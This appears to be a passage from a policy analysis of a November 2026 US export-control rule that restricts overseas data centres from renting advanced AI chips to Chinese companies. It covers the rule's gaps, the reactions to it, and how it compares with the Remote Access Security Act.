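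The government might argue that the deal did need a licence in 2025. Greenberg Traurig describe the 2023 requirement as covering exports *to* Chinese companies, but BIS, in its introduction to the new rule, describes the same requirement as covering exports *for* them. Indosat reportedly bought its racks after it had found INF Tech as a customer, so one could say that Aivres exported them for INF Tech, although they went to Indosat. That reading seems a stretch, given that BIS watched such deals become common and waited until late 2026 to regulate them.

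A court might never decide the matter, because ECRA exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual kind of legal challenge and few operators will want to sue the agency that licenses their chips.

### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Separately, the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the final users are or how few chips are sent. BIS explains that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

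This may matter more to Indosat than section 744.24, because its suppliers need a licence even if all its tenants are Indonesian. The rule therefore lets BIS ask about tenants before any chips arrive, and reduces the number of small rentals that can stay below the threshold.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, as long as the exporter files reports. Amazon and Microsoft can keep filling their data centres in Malaysia while local competitors wait for licences, though both companies must still follow section 744.24 if they serve Chinese customers above the limit. The exemption makes sense for enforcement because US authorities can reach American companies more easily, but local operators will see it as an advantage for their American rivals.

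The same document rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had promised 18 months earlier not to enforce. That rule would have sorted countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), the first would have been exempt from licensing, the second could have expected licences to be approved, and the third, which included China, could have expected refusal. The rule was also meant to limit China's use of data centres abroad. The November rule has a similar aim but is much narrower, since it adds a licence requirement for only five countries and otherwise focuses on the customer.

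The control on the weights of advanced closed AI models ended with the Diffusion Rule. A Chinese tenant that trains such a model abroad can therefore bring it home without an export licence for the weights. This changes little in practice, because BIS never enforced the control. But the government now depends entirely on stopping the training, since the November rule does not cover downloading the trained model.

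BIS kept one useful part of the old rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the "foreign direct product rule", which extends US controls to chips made abroad with American technology, still applies worldwide to advanced computing. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and without this provision the US would have a much weaker claim to jurisdiction over a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a Malaysian data centre.

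The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to show a factory that their chips fall outside the strictest controls. BIS wants to stop companies from restricted countries having advanced chips made elsewhere. This relates to rental only because a company that can't rent American chips has more reason to design its own.

### What the rule leaves open

The biggest gap is inside the United States, where there is no export for BIS to license. A Chinese company can still rent 10,000 Blackwell chips in Virginia without a licence, unless the provider knows of a forbidden use such as military intelligence.

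The rule may even make renting chips in the United States more attractive. Tan thought Chinese companies preferred other countries because American agencies can watch them more easily in the United States, but that was before foreign operators needed licences to serve them. A company that loses access to chips in Johor might accept some surveillance to keep training its models. That would be a strange result for a rule meant to keep Chinese companies off these chips, although the US government would at least know where the chips were being used.

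Companies can also stay below the threshold by renting from several operators. Ten unconnected data centres could each provide 757 H100s, or 7,570 in all, without any of them needing a licence under section 744.24. A customer could easily use these chips to run finished models for millions of users or test many small ones, but training one large model would be difficult because the chips have to exchange so much data. The customer could also link the sites through its own software, and it is unclear whether an operator unaware of the link would have done anything wrong. The five-country requirement limits this tactic in South-East Asia, but not in Japan or Europe.

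Hidden ownership is a problem for any rule that depends on who the customer is. An exporter has to look into its customer's ownership, but it may find only the company named on the contract. RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers to a Taiwanese company that used to import whisky. At 54,000 TPP a chip, the servers would total about 130 million TPP, almost 11 times the limit. The deal would need a licence if the servers were abroad and the real user were a Chinese company, but section 744.24 wouldn't apply if the user were Taiwanese. Nobody has shown that there is a Chinese user, and an exporter would have the same difficulty establishing who the user is.

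The headquarters test has a similar weakness. A start-up founded in Shanghai could set up a parent company in Singapore and move its management there. If the move is genuine, the company no longer counts as Chinese under the rule, even if most of its engineers stay in Shanghai. Minority ownership causes BIS more trouble in practice than in theory, because exporters have to look for "ownership or control" but the licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

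It is unclear whether the rule covers finished models, such as the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells to ByteDance. BIS refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power and mentions running models as well as training them, so a strict official could argue that such services count. A company could reply that it sells answers without giving customers access to computing power in any ordinary sense. The comment period would be a good time for BIS to settle this.

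### How people reacted

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule on the day of its release as "an important step". His statement appeared under a stronger headline, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The rule does close the loophole for large new rentals abroad, as long as BIS refuses the licences, but not for American data centres.

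China objected at once. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone, according to EconoTimes, but didn't specify any. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. The warning deserves some weight because China has used rare earths to retaliate against American controls before, but governments also make such statements when they plan to do little.

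BIS also threatened the countries where the data centres are. It will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion", and the possible consequences include import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system. Import restrictions are remarkable because they would punish a country's other exporters for what its data centres do. Singapore's prime minister had already spoken out against such evasion. Whether the other four governments agree may depend on how quickly BIS grants licences to operators with no Chinese tenants.

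The law firms mostly treated the rule as a compliance problem. Wiley advised data centre operators, exporters of computing equipment and chip factories to update their procedures. Morrison Foerster also told clients to consider raising their concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations. An exporter with chips already on their way gets a conditional grace period of only 30 days, and an existing operator has 90 days to apply and get an answer from BIS, a small agency.

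Nvidia had begun to restrict the trade before BIS did, by requiring overseas partners to get at least 51% of their business from outside China. The two limits work differently. A partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's quota, but it would exceed the government's limit more than five times over. A partner with 500 H100s could rent them all to one Chinese customer under section 744.24, but it would violate Nvidia's quota. Nvidia's decision to stop server shipments to four South-East Asian countries suggests it didn't think the quota would be enough.

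### What the Remote Access Security Act would still add

The November rule requires companies to get a licence now, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would only give the Commerce Department a power to use later. The bill would still apply to several cases that the rule can't cover or covers on doubtful legal authority.

| | November 2026 rule | H.R. 2683 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Passed the House, waiting in the Senate Banking Committee |
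| Activity that needs a licence | Sending chips to certain data centres abroad, or changing their use there | Remote access itself, if Commerce decides to require a licence |
| Chips in US data centres | Not covered | Covered when a foreign person uses them from elsewhere |
| Customers | Companies from Macau and arms-embargoed countries | Any foreign person |
| Size limit | More than 12,000,000 TPP | None, though Commerce could set one |
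| Customer's own liability | None for the access itself | Penalties for unlicensed access |

The most important difference concerns data centres in the United States. IST said the bill was meant to make clear that US export control authority covers some foreign access to computing power hosted in the country. BIS could use that authority to apply the same rule to identical rentals in Virginia and Malaysia. The bill would still not cover a Chinese-owned company incorporated in California, because it applies only to foreign persons.

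The bill would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating existing rentals. BIS could require a licence for continued access without having to establish that a transfer had occurred, and it could stop arguing about what the 2023 requirement meant. It could also act against a customer that lied to its provider, whereas the rule mostly creates legal risk for the provider's supplier.

A statutory power would also last longer than the November rule. BIS can withdraw the rule, as it did the AI Diffusion Rule, so a future administration could end it without asking Congress. That administration couldn't withdraw the power in H.R. 2683, but it could decline to use it, as two administrations did with much of their power over chip exports. To ensure that rental stays restricted, Congress would have to write the restriction itself into law, which neither the House bill nor the Senate bill does.

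The other chip bills in the Senate wouldn't fill this gap. AP lists proposals to let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, to track chips after export, and to press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls. Tracking would help BIS find moved or smuggled chips, but it would do little to detect rentals, because a rented chip is usually where its owner said it would be.

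There is no sign that BIS has changed the rule since publishing it. The bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, 16 days before the comment period closes, unless Congress acts first. Existing operators will probably have to apply for their licences before BIS answers the comments.
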